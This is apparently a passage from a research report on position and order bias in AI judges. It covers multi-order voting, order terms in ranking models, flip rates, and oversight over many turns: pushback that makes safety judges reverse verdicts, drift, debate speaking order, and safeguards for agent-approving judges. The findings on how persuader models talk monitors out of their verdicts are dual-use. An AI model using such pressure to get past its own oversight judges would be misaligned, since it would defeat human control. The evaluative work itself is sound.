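| Three orders | 3 | 89.33% | 87.00% |
| Seven orders | 7 | 89.33% | 88.00% |
| Seven orders, all run three times | 21 | 91.33% | 89.67% |

The main reported result, a rise from 86.00% to 91.33%, is in the last row and took 21 calls per item. A single pass through seven orders gained 3.3 points for GPT-5.4, and three orders gained as much. Repeating one order gained nothing, so the benefit comes from changing the order, not from asking again. For GPT-5.4, the full procedure corrected errors on 21 items and introduced errors on 5. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it corrected 17 and introduced 7, a difference that could be due to chance.

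The method assumes that the judge is right in most orders and that its errors differ from one order to the next. If the errors were independent, a majority of seven verdicts, each right 86% of the time, would be right 99% of the time. The actual accuracy was far lower, so the judges must have repeated many of their errors in most orders.

Repeated votes from an AI judge generally share the same errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that increasing the number of votes from one to five raised a small Qwen3 judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. They estimated a correlation of at least 0.94 between the errors of repeated Qwen3 votes. Mixing judges from different model families didn't make the errors independent either.

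Averaging over different orders of a list can fail to improve accuracy. Li and colleagues showed JEV 100 sets of four answers in four rotations, so that every answer appeared once in every position. Accuracy was 72% for a single rotation and 70% for the average, and the interval for the change was −4 to 0 points. This design balanced the positions better than seven orders can, since seven isn't divisible by four. The two studies used different judges and the JEV sample was small, so the gain for GPT-5.4 is promising, but evaluators can't assume their own judge will show it.

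### Adding order to a ranking model

Evaluators often turn pairwise verdicts into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a score and sets the log-odds that one beats another to the difference between their scores. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add a term for order:

log-odds(judge k prefers i to j) = sₖᵢ − sₖⱼ + a × bₖ

sₖᵢ is judge k's score for system i, and a is +1 when i comes first and −1 when it comes second. The order effect bₖ is positive for a judge that favors the first slot. For the judge in the worked example, bₖ is the logarithm of 0.64/0.36, or 0.58. *BayesJudge* used the same idea for single pairs. Fitting the model estimates the scores and the order effect together, but the ranking uses only the scores.

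This correction needs no extra verdicts, but the order must vary in a way that separates position bias from quality. Suppose evaluators compare new systems only with old ones and always put the new system first. A judge that favors the first slot would then produce the same data as an unbiased judge would if the new systems were better. Evaluators can separate the two explanations by showing at least one pair in both orders, or by comparing three systems in a cycle, with A before B, B before C, and C before A. Adding the three log-odds for the cycle cancels the systems' scores and leaves 3b.

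The model also assumes that a judge's order effect is the same for every pair. Changing a prompt's layout can reverse which slot a judge favors, so for an evaluation that mixes layouts, the model would need a separate order effect for each layout.

Averaging the results from the two orders and then fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry model is not equivalent to fitting a model with a term for order. Suppose that, without an order effect, X would beat Y 70% of the time and Y would beat Z 70% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then implies that X would beat Z 84% of the time. If the judge picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time, the averaged win rates are 58% for X over Y, 58% for Y over Z and 68% for X over Z. But two win rates of 58% imply 66% for X over Z, so no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all three results. The ranking stays the same, but the estimated distances between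 the systems are slightly wrong.

The order term is most useful when most comparisons present the answers in the same order. Cai and colleagues tested this with five order-sensitive judges, swapping the answers in only 5% of comparisons. A model that pooled the verdicts and ignored order predicted human preferences much worse than it did with balanced data, while the performance of models with an order term stayed stable.

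### Why symmetry doesn't make the judge right

Swapping the order of the answers removes only the part of a judge's preference that depends on the slot. In the example of two equally good systems, if A writes longer answers and the judge has no slot preference but picks the longer answer 64% of the time, A wins 64% of comparisons in every design in the first table, including the one that uses both orders.

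Length is also much harder to correct for than order. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) models the judge's log-odds as the sum of the difference in quality between two answers, c times their difference in a feature x such as elaboration, and an order term. For any δ, adding δx to every answer's quality and subtracting δ from c leaves every prediction unchanged. So no number of comparisons can show whether a judge favors elaborate answers because they are elaborate or because they are better. In 48 sets of real judgments, collecting 26 times as many comparisons added no information about which explanation was right.

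Evaluators can avoid the problem when testing for order effects because they can show the same answer in each position. Xu and colleagues do the same for elaboration by presenting the same content in a short and a long version. GPT-4o-mini preferred the more elaborate version every time.

Other errors require labels from people. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations (2025)* deals with judges that mark single answers as correct or incorrect. Let θ be the true share of correct answers, q₁ the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer, and q₀ the chance that it rejects an incorrect one. The share it accepts is

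p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for the true share of correct answers gives θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1). If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers (q₁ = 0.9) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones (q₀ = 0.7), a system that is right half the time would get a score of 60% (p = 0.6). The formula recovers the 50%, but evaluators need a sample with trusted labels to estimate q₁ and q₀, and those estimates add uncertainty.

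*DIAL* corrects a ranking by removing each judge's order effect, finding the pattern of scores that the judges share, and then using human comparisons to estimate how that pattern relates to human preferences. In the simplest version, the human labels set only a single number, the scale. With 20 systems, a ranking from human labels alone must estimate 19 differences between scores. For large samples, the theory therefore implies that the simplest version needs about a nineteenth as many human labels for the same accuracy, provided that people share the judges' ranking.

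If they don't, the simple version stays wrong however many labels it gets, because changing the scale can't reorder the systems (except by reversing the whole list). The adaptive version fits both kinds of data at once:

total error = error on human comparisons + λ × error on judge comparisons

The weight λ controls how much the ranking relies on the judges. The method uses the value of λ that it estimates would best predict a human comparison left out of the fit.

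Cai and colleagues tested this with 21 judges and more than 410,000 verdicts. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, *DIAL* ranked 20 systems well with few human labels. A model using human labels alone needed 800 to give usable scores in every trial. With 800 or more, a simpler method that combined human labels with the same debiased judges came within 0.013 of *DIAL* on a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. *DIAL* therefore helps most when there are few human labels. With only 2,000 judge verdicts, the adaptive version improved as human labels accumulated, but the simple version hardly did.

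### Do inconsistent pairs matter?

Brocai and Becker argued in *Pair Difficulty Matters* (September 2026) that flip rates make judges look worse than they are. Evaluators usually want a ranking, and the pairs that flip tend to be the close ones, which affect the ranking least.

Their argument starts from the Bradley-Terry model, in which two texts whose scores differ by Δ have possible verdicts whose log-probabilities also differ by Δ. A flip rate therefore gives equal weight to reversals with very different effects. Reversing a verdict on a near tie barely changes how well a given ranking fits the data, while reversing one on a wide gap makes the correct ranking fit much worse.

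Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with people on 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The more the errors fell on pairs with a wide gap in quality, the worse the resulting ranking. They then had six small models compare items within two human-rated collections, 200 school reading passages and 200 student essays, showing each pair in both orders. The table shows how closely a judge's consistency tracked the accuracy of its ranking across the twelve combinations of judge and collection.

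| Pairs used to measure consistency | Correlation with ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.56 |
| Closest quarter | 0.25 |
| Widest quarter | 0.90 |

Only the last correlation was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. With twelve data points, the study could easily miss a moderate relationship, so it doesn't show that overall consistency is useless.

Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict on 22% of the reading pairs when the order was swapped, and whenever its verdict changed, it had chosen the first slot both times. Its ranking still had a correlation of 0.68 with the human one, about the same as the 0.69 of GPT-5.4-nano, which kept its verdict on 78% of the pairs.

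But Gemma's ranking was good only because the researchers had used both orders, which turned its flips into ties. If each pair had appeared once, with the passages always in the same sequence, passages early in the sequence would have won many comparisons because of their position. The argument for tolerating flips therefore applies only after the order has been balanced.

It also depends on having many verdicts to combine. When an AI judge decides one appeal or approves one payment, no other verdict offsets an error for the person affected. Flips also occur outside near ties. On the quarter of pairs with the widest gaps, five of the six models changed 3% to 16% of their verdicts, and Gemma 3 4B changed about half.

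Close contests are another exception, as Brocai and Becker acknowledge for leaderboards of similar systems. Suppose one system leads another by 20 Elo points, enough to win 53% of comparisons. If the judge from the worked example always sees that system second, it wins 39%. Choosing the top few items from a long list has the same problem, because the result depends on the pairs near the cutoff. Xu and colleagues therefore run extra comparisons near the cutoff and treat those far from it as a waste of money.

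Judgments used as rewards fail the test most clearly, since nearly all the pairs are close. Feng and colleagues designed their set of six answers from a single model to imitate two such uses, reinforcement learning and rejection sampling (generating several answers and keeping the best). Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. In reinforcement learning, the noise can average out over many comparisons, but this takes extra verdicts. In rejection sampling, the judge's choice goes straight to the user or into the training data. The gains from permuting lists of four show that order can change that choice often enough to matter.

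Some of this inconsistency may be unavoidable. When Feng and colleagues gave people the same kind of task, the participants' inconsistency reached 33% on complex questions. A judge that changes its verdict on a close pair may be failing at something its human reviewers can't always do reliably either.

### What a report should state about order

Official guidance covers AI judges but doesn't yet give a rule about order. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (July 2026) is a guide for outside evaluators. The network's members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. The guide advises evaluators to compare a judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample, check the judge for bias, run several trials per item, and keep the judge's logs and prompts, but its advice on judges does not mention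 presentation order. It builds on a US draft, AI 800-2, which NIST opened for comment in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

Researchers have proposed more specific standards. *Right Order, Wrong Scale (2026)* asks evaluators to randomize or balance the order of the answers, report how sensitive the judge is to position, and give the share of comparisons that ended in a decision. Yang and colleagues also recommend reporting the result of swapping the answers, the rule for ties, and the correlation between errors in repeated votes.

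They also ask for the rule the software follows when it can't read a verdict. In their own experiment with debates between judges, the program recorded an unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A. A rule like that makes the results favor answer A even if the judge has no slot preference, and a reader who sees only the results would blame the model.

Together with the evidence on layouts and ties, these proposals suggest that a report should state:

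1. how the evaluators chose the order, and how many verdicts they collected per pair in each order;
2. the judge's exact version, its settings, and the full layout of the prompt;
3. the flip rate, the slot preference and the repeat-run rate, measured on the evaluation's own material;
4. whether the judge could call a tie, and how flips, ties and unreadable verdicts entered the final figure;
5. any order term or averaging formula, with the result before and after the correction;
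6. how often the corrected verdicts agreed with human labels, with close and clear cases shown separately where possible.

A high score for consistency on reruns can't replace the third item, because a judge can be consistent and still biased, as some of those tested by Norman and colleagues were.

Reporting a separate win rate for each order is the most informative addition to an evaluation's results, and also the easiest, because an evaluation that uses both orders already contains these rates. For the two equal systems in the worked example, reporting "64% when first, 36% when second" instead of "50%" shows how strongly the judge favored the first slot.

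## What order dependence does to oversight over many turns

In oversight over many turns, an AI judge works from a transcript that is already long or that grows during the task. The judge may read a whole conversation and decide whether the assistant behaved safely, grade a series of items in one session, pick the winner of a debate, or approve an agent's requests one by one (an agent is a model that acts through software tools, such as by running code or sending email).

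Swapping the order is harder over many turns than in a pairwise comparison, because later turns depend on earlier ones. A rebuttal answers a particular argument, and an agent usually bases its second request on what the first one returned. Researchers can still vary the order of unrelated items in a series, which side speaks first in a debate, and whether the judge sees an argument before or after giving its first verdict.

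### Pushback on an AI judge

Most AI judges today give one verdict and never receive a reply. That could change with automated appeals, in which a user whose post a judge removed, or a model acting for that user, argues for a different decision. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested how nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI respond to such challenges. The models judged seven tasks, such as deciding whether a chatbot's reply was safe, whether a comment was toxic or whether a model had written a text. Each task had a yes/no version and a version scored from 1 to 5.

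The study counts a verdict as flipped when it differs from the judge's first verdict, given without pressure. On the 1–5 scale, the score has to move at least two places, or from the middle to either end. The table shows the share of verdicts that had flipped after one challenge and after ten.

| Challenge | Yes/no, after 1 | Yes/no, after 10 | 1–5 scale, after 1 | 1–5 scale, after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
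| "Are you sure?" | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| A counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| An argument credited to an expert | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Arguments credited to three reviewers | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| A mixture of these | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
| Replies written by a persuader model | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

According to the paper's summary, judges changed 25% to 71% of their verdicts under fixed pushback. Those figures match the lowest and highest task averages for the yes/no questions when the judge was told that three reviewers disagreed, which was the most effective scripted challenge. The range therefore shows variation between tasks, with all nine judges averaged together. Only "Are you sure?" is pushback in the strict sense, and it changed an average of 10% to 45% of verdicts across the fourteen versions of the tasks.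 The paper also reports 62% to 91% for the persuader model, but those figures count an item if any one of three persuaders succeeded.

The researchers chose borderline items for most tasks, which raised the share of verdicts that the scripted challenges changed. On an ordinary sample from one safety task, these challenges changed 12% to 20% of verdicts, compared with 18% to 29% on the borderline items. The persuaders succeeded about 70% of the time on both.

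Where the data had correct labels, 56% to 63% of the flips under scripted challenges moved away from the correct label, as did 70% of those under the persuader. Flips significantly favored the correct answer in only 3 of 60 combinations of task, scale and challenge. The paper concludes that the judges' tendency to give in outweighs any accurate reassessment.

That conclusion is right about the net result, but the judges may still have been better than chance at choosing which verdicts to change. Suppose a judge starts with 75 right verdicts out of 100 and changes 30, of which 18 were right and 12 were wrong. Its accuracy falls to 69%, and 60% of its flips are new errors. Yet it changed 48% of its wrong verdicts and only 24% of its right ones. If it had flipped verdicts at random, about 75% of the flips would have been errors. When most of a judge's verdicts are already right, reconsidering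 improves its accuracy only if it is much more likely to change a wrong verdict than a right one.

Some of the flips would also be reasonable if the messages were true. If a judge and three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, and all three reviewers disagree with the judge, the odds are 16 to 1 that the judge is wrong. But the researchers invented the reviewers and sent the message whichever verdict the judge had given. The judge's mistake was to accept a claim it couldn't check. A flip in response to "Are you sure?" is much harder to justify.

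The response format affected the direction of the flips as well as their number. Most flips on yes/no questions went toward the stricter verdict, such as "unsafe", while most on the 1–5 scale went toward a more lenient score. Moving a safety judge from yes/no answers to a scale might therefore reduce flips but make the remaining ones more likely to let harmful material through.

An ordinary order test would have missed nearly all of this. When the researchers swapped the order of two opposing arguments, only 2% to 6% of the judges' verdicts changed. The last column below shows the share of verdicts each judge kept under pressure, averaged over the six kinds of challenge.

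| Judge | Changed when two arguments swapped | Kept under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.9% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.0% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.7% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.9% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 3.3% | 42% |
| Grok-4.1 | 4.1% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.3% | 79% |
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | 5.4% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.4% | 80% |

The judges that the swap affected least were often the easiest to talk out of a verdict, so a swap test can't replace a pushback test. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.72, although nine models are too few to establish a general rule.

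How often a verdict changes also depends on which model is doing the persuading. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded itself to change 70% of its verdicts but changed only 47% of those from other developers' models. Grok-4.1 Reasoning changed 19% of its own verdicts and 36% of those from other developers' models. Anyone who uses one model both to argue and to judge should test that pairing directly.

### Drift across a series of verdicts

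Grading many items in one conversation is often cheaper than starting a new one for each, but it leaves the earlier verdicts in the prompt. In *AMEL* ("accumulated message effect on LLM judgments"), Temkit (2026) tested whether those verdicts influence later ones. Twelve models answered yes/no questions about whether code was ready for production, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each test item came either in a new conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 other items with their verdicts filled in. The earlier verdicts were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

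The average shift Temkit reports was small, about five percentage points, or d = −0.17, where d is the average shift divided by its standard deviation. A model's most common verdict over ten runs changed in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, though some of those changes must be due to chance.

The effect was largest on the items that most needed a careful judge. The value of d was −0.36 on items where a model's answers in new conversations had varied most, and −0.15 on items where it had given the same answer every time. Items that Temkit had labeled ambiguous in advance also shifted more than clear ones. The effect was about the same after five earlier verdicts as after fifty.

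It is less clear which way the history pushes a judge. Temkit reports a shift toward "no" of about 11 points after mostly-"no" histories and 10 points after balanced ones, and a shift toward "yes" of 5 points after mostly-"yes" histories. But by the paper's formula, the negative scores for mostly-"no" and balanced histories mean that "no" became less common. A follow-up experiment supports that reading: on the code questions, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B began with a probability of "yes" of only 13% to 14%, and both mostly-"yes" and mostly-"no" histories raised it. For Llama, the main experiment reports a 45-point shift on the same questions after a balanced history. That shift can hardly be toward "no", because "no" already had a probability of about 86%. The study is good evidence that a history of verdicts changes later ones, but it doesn't settle whether a run of rejections makes the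 next rejection more likely.

Most of these comparisons are between a history and no history, so they don't test order. One experiment did test it, placing five mostly-"no" turns at the start of a balanced 50-turn history, at the end, or spread through it. The scores were almost identical, at −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38, and Temkit concludes that position is irrelevant. But a fully balanced history gave the same two models an average of about −0.38 on the same questions. The five skewed turns seem to have had no effect, so moving them could hardly have changed the scores.

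Replacing the earlier verdicts with fifty trivia questions and answers produced a smaller shift, −0.05 for Nano and −0.18 for Llama, compared with −0.30 and −0.45 after balanced verdicts. So in these two models, most of the effect came from the earlier judging, not the length of the conversation.

### Speaking order in debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. In a sequential debate, the second speaker sees the first speaker's argument before writing and has the last word. In a simultaneous debate, both models write each round's argument without seeing the other's.

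Early experiments found that AI judges favor whoever speaks last. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024) used online debates between people, selected so that each side won equally often whether it opened or closed. With the sides labeled A and B, GPT-3.5 picked the closing side about 64% of the time, and GPT-4 also leaned that way. In the original, unbalanced collection, the audience voted for the closing side 67.5% of the time, so people may share the preference, or speaking last may help a debater. *Debatrix* (2024) found a more extreme preference in competition debates among four teams. GPT-4 always chose one of the two teams that spoke in the second half, usually the one that spoke last. The paper suggests that the last speaker seems more convincing because nobody can answer it.

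Accuracy is a poor measure of a judge's preference for the last speaker. If the correct side speaks last in half the debates, that preference can correct about as many verdicts as it makes wrong. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found no significant difference in judges' accuracy between sequential and simultaneous debates, but this does not rule out the bias. The study did find position bias in its judges, and more of it in debates than in other formats. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also reports judges that kept choosing answer A after the arguments had been swapped.

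Speaking order had a clearer effect in a later study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku judged sequential debates between four stronger models on moral and other subjective questions. In five of the six pairings of debaters, the second speaker won significantly more often than expected by chance.

The study's design may also help explain that result. The first speaker chose its position after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with the speaker's earlier opinion. It often switched sides to please that judge, and the second speaker took the other side. The real judge had no such personality, and the models were less persuasive when they argued against their own opinions. Some first speakers may therefore have lost because of the side they chose.

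Carro and colleagues also explain that they couldn't check this by swapping the turns, because the second speaker in a sequential debate replies to the first, and reversing their texts makes the exchange incoherent. When the arguments are simultaneous, neither text within a round replies to the other, so a researcher can show the judge the same texts in both orders.

The same group's newest paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used that design. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, and the researchers swapped the arguments within each round. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.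 Balancing the order removes one source of error, but these results show that it doesn't make debate reliably useful to an AI judge.

Speaking first can be an advantage when the debaters decide the answer themselves. In *When Order Matters* (2026), models discussed a question in turn and the majority answer won. The first speaker had more influence on the result, and putting the stronger model last lowered accuracy. Unlike an outside judge, who reads a finished transcript, later speakers form their answers after seeing the first speaker's. The advantage may fade as the discussion goes on. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders for three models and found that order affected the attitudes they expressed early on, but generally not in their closing remarks.

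Speaking order has fewer chances to affect the judgment in a shorter debate. In tests on code and logic problems, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference to the judge. One independent critique of the proposed answer gave most of the benefit with less compute. This worked only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them.

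### Safeguards and what they cost

Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, found that judges that authorize agents' actions can decide differently when the same evidence arrives in a different order. The table compares five safeguards for judging over many turns.

| Safeguard | Main cost | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh context for each item | Processing the instructions again for every item | Removes earlier verdicts by design; used as the baseline in tests |
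| One verdict after all the evidence | Delay | Tested on people and on ordinary tasks; only indirect evidence for appeals |
| A neutral restatement before judging | An extra model call, which can add errors | Proposed for judges; mixed results from related tests |
| Random order for independent items | Almost nothing | Tested in debates; weak evidence for a series of verdicts |
| Referral to a person when orders disagree | Several model calls and people's time | Researchers have tested the agreement rule; referral is a proposal |

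Judging each item in a fresh context is the simplest choice when the items are unrelated, and Temkit recommends it wherever a wrong verdict would have serious consequences. If that is too expensive to do for every item, the uncertain ones should get priority, because earlier verdicts affect them most. A fresh context doesn't help with a single long conversation, which the judge has to read as a whole.

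Waiting for all the evidence keeps the judge from committing early. In the guilt-rating study, asking for a rating halfway through widened the order effect in both people and GPT models. GPT-4o also solved more problems in a new conversation than in the old one after a full reminder. An appeal could similarly give a new judge the case and both sides' arguments together, without the first verdict. *Jagged Judges* supports this indirectly. A counterargument presented after the verdict changed 19% of yes/no verdicts, but when both arguments were in the prompt from the start, their order rarely mattered. The comparison is rough because only the second test gave each side an argument. Waiting doesn't suit an agent that needs permission for each action, since the harm may come before the final verdict.

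In a neutral restatement, one model would rewrite the transcript as a list of claims, each with its source, its date and any earlier claim it answers, and a second model would judge the list. This removes the judge's own earlier replies and allows some of the material to be reordered. Rewriting a user's messages as one instruction helped models complete ordinary tasks. But the summaries in Lin and colleagues' study often presented open questions as settled, and a judge that sees only the restatement can't notice such a mistake.

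Randomizing the order takes almost no extra compute and keeps order bias from skewing averages, though the bias can still affect single verdicts. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found randomization sufficient for debates, since judging each question in both orders roughly doubled the compute without significantly improving accuracy.

Temkit recommends mixing items likely to pass with items likely to fail when a model gives a series of verdicts. In the supporting test, three models judged 21 items in one conversation. When the items ran from good to bad, the share of "no" verdicts rose from 7% to 100%, which Temkit describes as drift. But the items were getting worse, so most of that rise should have happened anyway. Mixing the items removed the trend but moved the verdicts further from those given in fresh conversations (d = −0.46, compared with −0.07 for sorted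 items). The test therefore gives little reason to think mixing works.

Comparing several orders can identify decisions that a judge shouldn't make alone. Bounite and Iklassov had judges consider each proposed action three times, with the evidence in different orders, and abstain unless all three decisions agreed. Depending on the judge, contradictory decisions about the same request fell from 3–47% of proposals to 0–2%. The method required three model calls instead of one, and the judges abstained on 5% to 65% of proposals. With 1,000 requests a day, a person would have to review 50 to 650 of them.

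Disagreement between models may predict which verdicts will flip under pressure better than disagreement between orders does. In *Jagged Judges*, the strength of the nine models' initial agreement had an average correlation of 0.59 in magnitude with flipping, compared with 0.37 for whether a verdict survived a swap in order. However, polling nine models costs more than running one judge twice.

Human reviewers won't always settle the cases referred to them. In one of the safety tasks, verdicts flipped 37% of the time where human annotators had disagreed about the label, compared with 27% where they had been unanimous, so a referral system will tend to select cases that divide people too. Rhetoric can also sway human reviewers. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories. Techniques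 such as jargon, extra length and fallacious reasoning moved their verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.
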